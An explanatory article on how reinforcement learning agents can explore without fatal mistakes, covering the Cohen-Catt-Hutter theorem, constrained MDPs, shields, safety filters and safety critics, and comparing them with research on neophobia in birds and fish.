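# How animals explore new environments safely, and whether reinforcement learning can borrow it

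## Exploration when some mistakes cannot be undone

Safe exploration means learning about an environment while keeping the harm done during learning acceptably low. Any animal that enters unfamiliar ground faces this problem, since a plant it samples may be poisonous and a gap it looks into may hold a snake. Engineers face it too in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, sometimes with a robot's body) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Trial and error works well when errors do little harm, but it becomes a problem when the agent may not survive an error.

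### How a reinforcement learner learns

Suppose a small wheeled robot is on the landing of an unfamiliar building. One exit leads to a charging dock, two lead to empty rooms, and the fourth is an open stairwell. Each place the robot can be in is a *state*, and leaving by a given exit is an *action*. After each action the robot receives a number called the *reward*, such as 10 for the dock or 0 for an empty room. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward expected from it, so a corridor that gives no reward can still have a high value if it leads to the dock.

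The robot does not know these values at first and has to estimate them. Suppose its estimate for the north exit is 4, and north turns out to lead to the dock. The *prediction error* is what happened minus what the robot expected, 10 − 4 = 6. The robot then moves its estimate part of the way towards the outcome (say a tenth of the way, from 4 to 4.6), and repeated visits bring it close to 10. When the reward is several steps away, the error becomes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate of the value of the state just reached, minus the value expected beforehand. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so rewards further in the future count for less. These updates spread the dock's value backwards through the corridors that lead to it.

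All of this depends on having an outcome to learn from. The robot finds out about an exit by using it.

If the robot always takes the exit with the highest estimate, it may settle for a mediocre one and never find the dock. To collect reward it should *exploit* what it knows, but to improve its estimates it should *explore*, which means sometimes choosing actions that look worse. One common remedy is the *epsilon-greedy* rule, under which the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one on a small fraction of steps. Another is optimism about the unknown. The R-max algorithm adds a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere to every action the agent does not yet know well, so unfamiliar actions look excellent until experience corrects the estimates. Dario Amodei and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that neither rule does anything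 to avoid danger.

Suppose the robot acts at random on 5% of steps, and one of the four actions available at each step is fatal. Even if its deliberate choices are all safe, each step carries a risk of 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25%. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 28%, and its chance of surviving 500 is about 0.2%. Learning does not reduce this risk, because the random actions don't depend on what the robot has learned. Cutting the random steps to one in a thousand raises survival over 100 steps to about 97.5%, but survival over 10,000 steps is still only 8%, and the robot explores fifty times more slowly. An optimistic robot does worse because it deliberately chooses unfamiliar exits. If one try is enough to make an exit familiar, an optimistic robot on the landing reaches the stairwell by its fourth choice at the latest.

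### The assumption that every mistake can be repaired

The mathematical guarantees behind these methods usually rest on *ergodicity*, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. An ergodic environment therefore has no *traps*, which are states from which the agent cannot recover. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) described the assumption informally as the idea that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They complained that researchers present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to its starting point.

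Traps also make averages misleading. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points per successful trip but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. The direct route looks better because it averages about 89 points per trip, but a destroyed robot earns nothing more. From the 23rd trip onwards, the safe route is ahead even in average total reward. After 100 trips it has earned 8,000 points, against an average of roughly 5,650 for the direct route, and 63% of the robots that took the direct route have been destroyed.

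The delivery robot and the robot on the landing face different kinds of uncertainty. The robot on the landing is uncertain which exit is the stairwell, and data would remove that uncertainty, which is called *epistemic*. The delivery robot's 1% risk in the crowd comes from chance, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. It stays at 1% however many trips the robot studies, so the only protection is to reduce the robot's exposure to it.

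An agent can misjudge safety if it combines its uncertainty about how the world works and the randomness within each possible world into a single average. Suppose a robot must return through a door that it believes is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through. In reality, the door opens on the first push if it is unlocked and never opens if it is locked. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a small counterexample of this sort, in which a policy is safe under the averaged model but unsafe under the beliefs that were averaged. They therefore kept the two kinds of uncertainty separate.

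### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for a large class of agents, a more intelligent exploration rule does not avoid these problems.

Their theorem concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate, such an agent's policy must eventually become as good as the best one available *from the agent's situation at that time*. That last condition makes the requirement quite weak. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs meets it, because no policy would do any better from there.

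The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the real environment never lets the agent approach maximal reward for the rest of time. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event one can describe either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something destroys the agent or the agent becomes unable to bring about its destruction by any means. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others.

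The proof relies on what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent has driven through the stairwell exit *n* times, survived, and will never do so again. Its experience is consistent with a world identical to this one except that attempt *n* + 1 brings maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to make the attempt, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. In any situation that keeps recurring, the agent therefore tries every course of action infinitely often. If one of them kills it with probability at least *p* each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero just as the 28% did. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

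The theorem sets no time limit on the destruction, which could come long after any robot's working life. It also applies only to agents that must do well in *every* computable world. An agent with a *prior*, a set of expectations it holds before any experience, can decide that some experiments are not worth making. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the outset, one test of the second button is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, another is worth less than 0.46, so the agent does best to keep pressing the first button forever.

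Cohen posted a short summary of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not simply to build agents of this second, Bayesian kind. Cohen answered that everything would then depend on the prior, because almost any policy, reckless or timid, is the best one under some prior. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, objected that some exploration is clearly safe. He tries foods without knowing whether he will like them, but is quite confident that they will not kill him. That seems right, but he did not gain this confidence by trying poisonous foods.

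An agent's knowledge of fatal dangers has to come from somewhere other than its own fatal trials. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee it a good result. It needs something more, such as prior knowledge or a mentor it can ask. An agent can also learn from near misses, but falling off a low kerb will teach it about stairwells only if it already treats the two as similar.

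### Dying in simulation

Most RL agents get this knowledge by failing where failure does no lasting harm. Jan Leike observed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent that loses an Atari game just starts again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes training mostly or entirely in simulation as the normal practice. The landing robot could fall down a simulated stairwell four thousand times, with a heavy penalty for each fall, before anyone switched on the real machine.

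A robot might end up with a perfectly safe policy without having learned it safely. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the reward and cost (the penalty for unsafe behavior) of the final policy. A robot that fell four thousand times during training can therefore score the same as one that never fell. OpenAI, which released the *Safety Gym* test environments in 2019, stated the harder aim of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

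The difference is harmless as long as all the learning happens in the simulator and the simulator contains everything that can go wrong. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to fall short on things that are hard to simulate, above all people, and expected training to move into the real world as a result. Plaut and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general agent will meet situations after its release that its laboratory did not include. If it keeps learning then, it is exploring again, this time without a reset. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when an agent is unsure how its surroundings will respond, every interaction is exploratory, including the ones meant to be routine.

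### Why researchers look to animals

Animals have to explore without resets, which is one reason some researchers hope that biology holds usable answers. A prominent example of this hope is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for applying neuroscience to AI safety. It presents the human brain as an attractive model partly because humans "explore the world safely", and it classes safe exploration under robustness, meaning an agent's ability to respond safely to the unexpected. The roadmap treats safe human exploration more as a premise than a finding, and the behaviour of toddlers suggests that the claim may need qualifying. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) makes the more guarded claim that people often try new things and come out "relatively unscathed", sometimes because they can picture a disaster before causing it.

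The theorem implies that the expectations and reflexes animals are born with are a better reason to study them than their safety record. A young mouse cannot learn from a fatal mistake, but it does not start from nothing. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report by Zador, Fellous and colleagues on a 2025 workshop of the US National Science Foundation, describes the genome as the product of countless "training" trials over evolutionary history, and contrasts this with the usual practice of starting an artificial network from random connections. Because a species can survive the loss of individuals, their deaths can shape what later generations inherit. This inheritance is the kind of prior that Cohen's Bayesian agent lacks a recipe for.

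The comparison also rests on a shared learning signal. Neuroscientists found that dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain signal reward prediction errors, the same quantity that corrects the landing robot's estimates. RL researchers had arrived at it independently. Mineault and colleagues warn against taking the likeness too far, because an animal's rewards arise inside it, come in many kinds, and fade as the animal is satisfied (water is little reward to an animal that has just drunk), whereas a standard RL agent has one fixed reward function.

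Mineault and colleagues propose isolating the brain's desirable properties rather than copying all of it, including its warlike habits and biases. They acknowledge that this is hard. One way to find out what the brain is optimising is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity most closely resembles the brain's. In vision, where this work is most advanced, the resemblance scores have stayed flat for about six years, and networks with quite different objectives often match the brain equally well.

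## How reinforcement learning keeps exploration safe

Any mechanism taken from animals has to compete with the methods engineers already use. Some limit the total harm an agent may do. Others block dangerous actions, predict danger from experience, or plan cautiously using a learned model of the world. These methods differ in what an agent must have before it starts and how much harm it does while learning.

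### Keeping reward and harm apart

The simplest way to make the landing robot careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something unsafe. Someone then has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the robot keeps doing unsafe things, and if it is too large, the robot never leaves its dock.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) avoids this choice by keeping two accounts. After each action the robot receives a reward and, separately, a *cost*, such as 1 for every second it spends within half a metre of the stairwell. Write J_R for the total reward that a policy brings on average, and J_C for the total cost. The robot's task is to

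maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where d is a limit set in advance. The engineer decides how much harm is acceptable, and the learning algorithm works out how much reward to give up for it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this the most widely adopted approach in safe RL, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their overview of the field around it.

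The limit d applies only to the average cost per episode. If a fall down the stairs counts as a cost of 1,000 and d is 25, a robot that falls in 2.5% of its episodes and incurs no other costs is within its limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs because they allow rare failures, which can still be catastrophic. Some researchers instead constrain the average of the worst cases (conditional value at risk), which helps but still allows some failures.

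### A price that rises after the harm

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. The algorithm scores each policy by the *Lagrangian*,

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

in which λ is the price of one unit of cost. It improves the policy at the current price, then corrects the price by

λ ← λ + α(J_C − d),

where α is a small step size and λ never falls below zero. The price therefore rises while the robot is over its limit and falls while the robot is under it.

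Suppose the robot makes rounds of deliveries by one of two routes. The shortcut runs along the edge of the stairwell and earns 100 points per round at a cost of 65. The detour earns 70 points at a cost of 5. The limit d is 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. The term λd is the same for both routes, so the robot only has to compare 100 − 65λ with 70 − 5λ.

| Round | λ | Shortcut score | Detour score | Route | Cost | New λ |
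|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 70 | shortcut | 65 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 74 | 68 | shortcut | 65 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 48 | 66 | detour | 5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 61 | 67 | detour | 5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 74 | 68 | shortcut | 65 | 0.8 |

From round 3 on, the robot repeats a pattern of two detours and a shortcut. Its average cost is then (5 + 5 + 65)/3 = 25, exactly the limit, and its average reward of 80 is the best that the limit allows. This is a success by the standard of the CMDP, even though the robot broke the limit in both of its first two rounds and breaks it again in every third round afterwards, each time with a cost 2.6 times the limit.

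Because λ is a running total of past violations, it rises only after the harm. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the same swings in full-scale training, with λ trailing the cost by a quarter of a cycle. It also notes that proofs of convergence had relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies many violations before λ takes full effect. With α at 0.001, our robot would take the shortcut 13 times before its first detour. Making λ react faster, however, makes the policy too conservative, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

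Starting with a high penalty would not solve this either, because the robot has to take the shortcut to find out how unsafe it is. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods through training, and all four noticeably exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

Better control of λ does reduce the harm. Stooke and colleagues used PID control, which makes λ respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as the running total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, added a running estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost. They tested all three versions with PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On a task in which a simulated car pushes a box, the agent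 was over the limit for an average of 68% of training with the plain Lagrangian, 62% with PID and 42% with the new controller. On a task in which a race car drives to a goal, the figures were 81%, 72% and 47%. Results varied a lot between runs, but even with the new controller, the agent averaged more than two-fifths of its training over the limit. Part of this is deliberate, because the new controller initially sets the limit at the untrained agent's cost, then tightens it gradually.

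*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to prevent violations rather than penalize them. It relies on a mathematical bound on how much the results of two similar policies can differ. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one for the highest predicted reward with a predicted cost below d. Stooke and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing that the constraints are *nearly* satisfied at every update. A small change to a safe policy should leave it roughly safe, but an untrained robot usually has no safe policy to start from. In a 2019 comparison on OpenAI's Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO.

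### Blocking actions with a shield

A *shield* blocks any action chosen by the policy that is too dangerous according to a formal model, before it reaches the robot's motors. To build one, engineers mark the states the robot must never enter and specify the probability of each action's outcomes. A computer then works backwards from the forbidden states to calculate the risk of each action. This is the average risk of the states the action may lead to, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible from then on.

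Suppose the robot is on a polished floor, one square away from the stairwell. According to the model, driving forward has a 10% chance of sliding the robot over the edge and a 90% chance of taking it to a square it can leave safely. The risk of driving forward is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%, while reversing has no risk. A shield with a 1% risk limit blocks the forward move. Because the calculation works back from later squares to earlier ones, the shield also blocks entry to a corridor that looks harmless but has no safe way out.

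*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind such a shield stays safe throughout learning, and that the shield does not rule out the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the safety-relevant part of the model is correct. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that engineers seldom have such a model. Their shield accepts a range for each probability (say, a 5–15% chance of sliding) and guards against every value in it. The agent can estimate these ranges from samples, though someone still has to collect the samples. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment and instead uses a risk budget and a learned estimate of future safety penalties.

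Shields are still rarely used in RL. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the engineering effort and expertise in formal methods that shields require. It offers software that connects a shield-building tool to standard RL programs.

A *safety filter* does a similar job for robots that move continuously, which have too many states to list. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action could take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. They proved that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. Because the filter keeps the agent out of fatal traps, even reckless exploration is harmless and the usual learning guarantees apply again.

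They tested approximate filters with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as it could without crossing a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and five of 150,000 steps on the circling task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and of an ordinary RL agent whose episodes ended at each violation. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and the ordinary agent had the most on the circling task.

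The count of zero failures covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes any failures from the earlier stage, when Oh and colleagues trained the emergency manoeuvre by RL in a simulator. The check also depends on a stationary car being safe, whereas a walking robot cannot simply stop in mid-stride.

On real machines, engineers have mostly used filters to make already trained policies safer. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) used a filter to enforce joint limits and prevent collisions on a Unitree H1 humanoid robot. A policy trained with a safe-RL method broke these limits 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times per second with it. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations. The engineers knew the joint limits in advance, whereas the landing robot lacks comparable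 information about the building.

### Learning to predict danger

A robot without a model can still learn to predict trouble by using a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns the same way as the robot's value estimates, but from costs instead of rewards.

Recovery RL, a method from 2021, pairs the critic with a second policy. The task policy proposes an action, and if the critic's estimate of the risk is too high, a *recovery policy* takes over and steers the robot back to safer ground. The task policy can then focus on reward. The critic's estimates depend on both policies, so they shift as the task policy changes. *RECREG* (2026) instead estimates whether the recovery policy alone could keep the robot safe, starting from a given state. When no available action looks safe, *FAITH* (2026) chooses the one with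 the lowest predicted harm.

A critic's estimate of safety doesn't guarantee it. When Oh and colleagues replaced the simulated check in their experiment with a learned estimate of safety, the car had fewer violations than under CPO or ordinary RL, but it no longer avoided them entirely. The estimates are also least accurate early in training, when the robot has encountered few dangers. If it has never encountered a stairwell, for example, the critic has no data showing that one is dangerous. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that on navigation tasks with rare costs, their critics at first underestimated the cost and the agents exceeded the limit.

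One remedy is to have people provide the near misses. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, trains its recovery policy on examples in which a human operator uses remote control to rescue a robot that is about to fail. The recovery policy only has to return the robot to where the task policy can resume, without solving the task itself.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

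A robot that learns a model of its surroundings can try out risky actions in the model first. But the model may be wrong about the places the robot has not visited. In pessimistic planning, the robot considers every model that fits its data and plans for the worst of them. For example, if a door may be locked, the robot plans as if it is locked.

SOOPER, a method that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed, is a recent example. The robot starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. It trains several neural networks to predict the results of its actions and treats disagreement between them as a measure of its uncertainty. Before each action, it adds up

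- the cost it has incurred so far in the episode,
- the cost it predicts if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy, and
- a penalty for the uncertainty of that prediction.

If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has incurred a cost of 10, and it predicts a further cost of 9 with an uncertainty penalty of 8. The total is 27, so the cautious policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 3, the total is 22 and the robot may go ahead. The robot can therefore do more as it learns more, without having tried risky actions to find out whether they were safe.

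The robot practices bolder behavior inside the model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the robot receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This encourages the robot to look for better behavior that is still safe. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, since data from those places give it more options. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also plans inside a learned model, but uses a Lagrangian penalty to limit predicted safety violations.

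Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SOOPER is very likely to stay within its expected-cost limit in every episode. In simulation, they trained cautious policies under altered physics, then let them continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout on all five tasks. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice the reward of its initial policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is among the better evidence that an agent can explore safely outside a simulator. However, the car was reset after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem, and animals have to learn that way.

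### What the benchmarks measure

Most published scores come from Safety Gym and its successors, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) and CRAX. In CRAX, simulated robots perform eight tasks, such as reaching goals between hazards or walking under a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained one ordinary RL method and seven safe-RL methods on all 24 versions, ten runs each, and called a final policy safe if its cost per episode was below 25.

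| Method | How it handles cost | Versions with a safe final policy | Versions with the highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a price λ | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts λ with PID control | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty during violations | 71% | 8 |
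| FOCOPS | takes small steps with bounded cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable at the end, but it rarely earned the highest reward. P3O had the best safe reward most often, but it was unsafe on more than a quarter of the versions. These results came from agents using ready-made measurements of the robot's body and surroundings. When the agents used camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the methods earned less reward and kept to the limit less reliably.

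The final scores also don't show how safe the methods were during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this separately for four of the methods, on the easiest level. P3O learned quickly but had the largest total violation on seven of the eight tasks. On a task in which a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, its speeding during training averaged more than double the amount allowed. Three of the four methods exceeded the allowed amount on that task during training, although all four had safe policies by the end. Each run lasted 500 million steps, equivalent to about 87 days of continuous movement for the humanoid.

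Li and colleagues developed COX-Q, which moves the agent's exploratory actions towards higher estimated reward but takes smaller steps when the predicted cost would exceed a limit. They trained it and four other methods for 512,000 steps in a traffic simulator, with one run per method and scenario and the cost limit set close to zero. At a junction without traffic lights, COX-Q collided or left the road 1,123 times during training. The finished policy had such accidents in 14 of 2,000 test trips, the best result of the five. CAL, an older method, had the fewest accidents in training, but it still had 739, followed by 24 in the test. PPO with PID control had 4,969 in training and 205 in the test.

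### What the agent must have before it starts

All of these methods need a signal of harm that arrives while the agent can still use it. This is easy in a benchmark, because the simulator stores the position of every hazard and can penalise the agent for coming close. The landing robot would need a sensor that detects the edge of a stairwell. If the only penalty comes from hitting the bottom, a Lagrangian method or a safety critic can't learn to avoid the stairs until the robot has fallen down them, and the robot may then be too damaged to use what it learned.

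Most of the stronger guarantees also require a safe starting point. SOOPER needs a cautious policy that is safe in every world the robot considers plausible, and Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in a state where the filter can still prevent failure. Lagrangian methods can start with an untrained policy, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the plain version exceeded its limit for most of its training.

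Safety also depends on the model of the environment. A shield is only as reliable as its transition probabilities, and a pessimistic planner is protected only if the environments it considers include the real one. The method used in practice can also differ from the one the theory describes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that, in theory, satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning, and reports policies that worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. But those policies were trained in simulation, with a version of the method that did not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

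Finally, many proofs assume that safety changes smoothly, so that nearby places are about equally safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a known limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. If the robot's current position scores at least 5 for safety, the minimum safe score is 2, and the score can fall by at most 1.5 per metre, then everywhere within 2 metres is safe to visit. This works for the stairwell if the score is the distance to the edge, which shrinks gradually as the robot approaches. It fails if the score is the height of the floor, which stays level up to the top step and then drops suddenly.

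## Why animals avoid unfamiliar things

Many animals avoid things simply because they are unfamiliar. Biologists call this safeguard *neophobia*, and it is cruder than the ones engineers build. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, describe the trade-off behind it. An animal that ignores a real threat may die, whereas one that avoids a harmless object misses only an opportunity, such as eating the food next to it.

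### Timing a bird at its food bowl

To measure neophobia, researchers usually put familiar food in the animal's usual bowl, place a strange object beside it, and time how long the animal takes to touch the food. As a control, they time the same animal on another day with the food alone. A bird that takes 200 seconds with the object and 20 seconds without it scores 180 seconds.

The control is needed because a slow bird may just not be hungry. Subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of hunger, though, since a starving bird may eat at once in both tests and score close to zero however strange the object is. Curiosity can also raise the score, because a bird that inspects the object before eating reaches the food late and looks neophobic even though it approached the object. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) raise a similar problem in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* with timing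 how soon an animal enters a new space, because an animal with little urge to explore can be as slow as a frightened one.

An object near food may also put an animal off even if it is familiar. Szabo and Ringler controlled for this in a test of 22 tokay geckos. They offered a cricket alone, beside a plastic leaf that had spent five days in the gecko's enclosure, or beside an unfamiliar piece of egg carton. Comparing the leaf with the carton separates the effect of novelty from the effect of having any object near the food. The largest study of neophobia had no such control.

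### Which birds hold back

That study comes from ManyBirds, a collaboration of 129 people in 24 countries. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, tested 1,439 birds of 136 species from 25 orders, the large groups biologists sort birds into. Each object was between a third and half the size of the bird, combined blue, yellow, green and red, and had nothing that looked like eyes, because eyes might suggest a predator. In the first round, 65% of the birds touched the food beside the object.

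Some birds took the test again about two weeks later, usually with a different object, and the wary ones tended to be wary again. For the delay in coming to food, repeatability (the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals) was 0.52 with the object present and 0.43 without it, so part of this consistency reflects how quickly a bird comes to food at all. For the difference between the two delays, repeatability was 0.27 in a model that also accounted for each species' ecology.

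Miller and colleagues then looked for species traits associated with a larger difference, controlling for how closely the species are related. A negative number in the table means less neophobia.

| Feature of the species or test | Change in score (seconds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional type of food in the diet | −62 | −109 to −13 |
| Non-migratory rather than migratory | −136 | −275 to −6 |
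| Nomadic rather than migratory | −164 | −539 to 226 |
| Each additional type of habitat | −4 | −42 to 39 |
| Each step towards more open habitat | 58 | −42 to 162 |
| Does well in human-altered habitat | 97 | −12 to 211 |
| Seasonal territory rather than none | 18 | −184 to 209 |
| Year-round territory rather than none | −81 | −310 to 141 |
| Heavier body (per log unit) | −5 | −67 to 51 |
| Domesticated | 12 | −207 to 231 |
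| Tested with other birds present | 22 | −28 to 75 |

Only the first two intervals exclude zero. By the diet estimate, a species that eats five types of food waits about four minutes less than a species that eats one. The diet result held in all four main analyses. The migration result is less certain, because its interval comes within six seconds of zero and migrants were slower to eat even without the object. When Miller and colleagues analysed the raw delays, the object delayed non-migrants 45 seconds less than migrants, with an interval from 96 seconds less to 5 seconds more.

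The remaining rows are weak evidence that those features don't matter. The interval for domestication includes effects of more than three minutes in either direction. In the raw delays, though, neophobia was stronger in wild species than in domesticated ones, in species of open habitats, and in birds tested in company. Miller and colleagues also report more neophobia in habitat specialists, but the coefficient in their table has the opposite sign. About 90% of the birds lived in zoos or laboratories, so the results may not apply to wild birds.

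### Two explanations that disagree about diet

Biologists have two main explanations for why some species avoid unfamiliar things more than others, a tendency called neophobia. Both grew out of the ornithologist Russell Greenberg's work. Under the *Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis*, neophobia keeps a species specialised. A young bird that grows up with few foods and places treats everything else as strange, avoids it as an adult, and so never widens its diet. Under the *Dangerous Niche Hypothesis*, neophobia protects animals, so it should be strongest where unfamiliar things are most likely to do harm.

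Miller and colleagues take their diet result as support for the first hypothesis and their migration result as support for the second, since a migrant has little time to learn the dangers of each place it stops in. *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic than Closely Related Resident Icterids* (Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that supports the claim about migrants. The researchers laid out food for eight wild populations of blackbirds in California and Mississippi and counted the birds for an hour, then put four identical objects, such as plastic pyramids, around the food for another hour. With the objects there, the number of migrants feeding fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level, while the number of residents never fell below about half. The purely resident populations were all in California, which could have exaggerated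 the contrast, but a weaker contrast also appeared within Mississippi.

Among the blackbirds, the species with the broadest diets were the most reluctant to return, the reverse of the ManyBirds result. With only eight populations, this could be chance. But Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues could explain it with the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, because an animal that samples many foods meets more harmful ones. Since greater wariness in either specialists or generalists would support one of the two hypotheses, diet can't decide between them unless someone also measures the danger. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues measured danger as persecution by people, but this did not explain their result, because persecution correlated with the number of habitats a species used, while neophobia correlated with the number of foods it ate.

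### Growing up in danger

Experiments with fish and tadpoles avoid this problem by controlling the danger directly. When a predator injures a fish, the fish's skin releases substances called alarm cues, which frighten nearby members of its species. Researchers can therefore make a tank seem dangerous without putting a predator in it. *Living in a risky world* describes earlier work in which exposing fish and amphibian larvae to this apparent danger several times a day for four days made them fear any new chemical cue. Those kept in low-risk conditions did not.

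Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, gave zebrafish 15 doses of alarm cues or plain water over five days. A day later, in an unfamiliar tank, the fish that had received alarm cues swam less, stayed nearer the bottom and took longer to venture to the top. Other fish from both groups had half an hour to get used to the tank before the researchers added the odour of rainbow trout, a predator the fish had never met. Only those that had received alarm cues reacted. Because trout eat fish, the treatment may have sensitised them to predators in particular. An equally new but harmless odour would have been a useful comparison. The fear of the new tank is better evidence of general wariness.

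Neophobia induced by danger can wear off. *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids* (Joyce, Demers and colleagues, 2016) found it in young cichlids a day after exposure to risk but not three weeks after. The researchers could not induce it in adult-sized fish. Uncertainty about danger also affects neophobia. *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace* (Demers, Chivers and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger response when the risk was unpredictable. *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses in Trinidadian guppies* (Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown, 2023) linked guppies' neophobia in Trinidadian streams to features such as water speed, which may limit the information a guppy gets about nearby threats.

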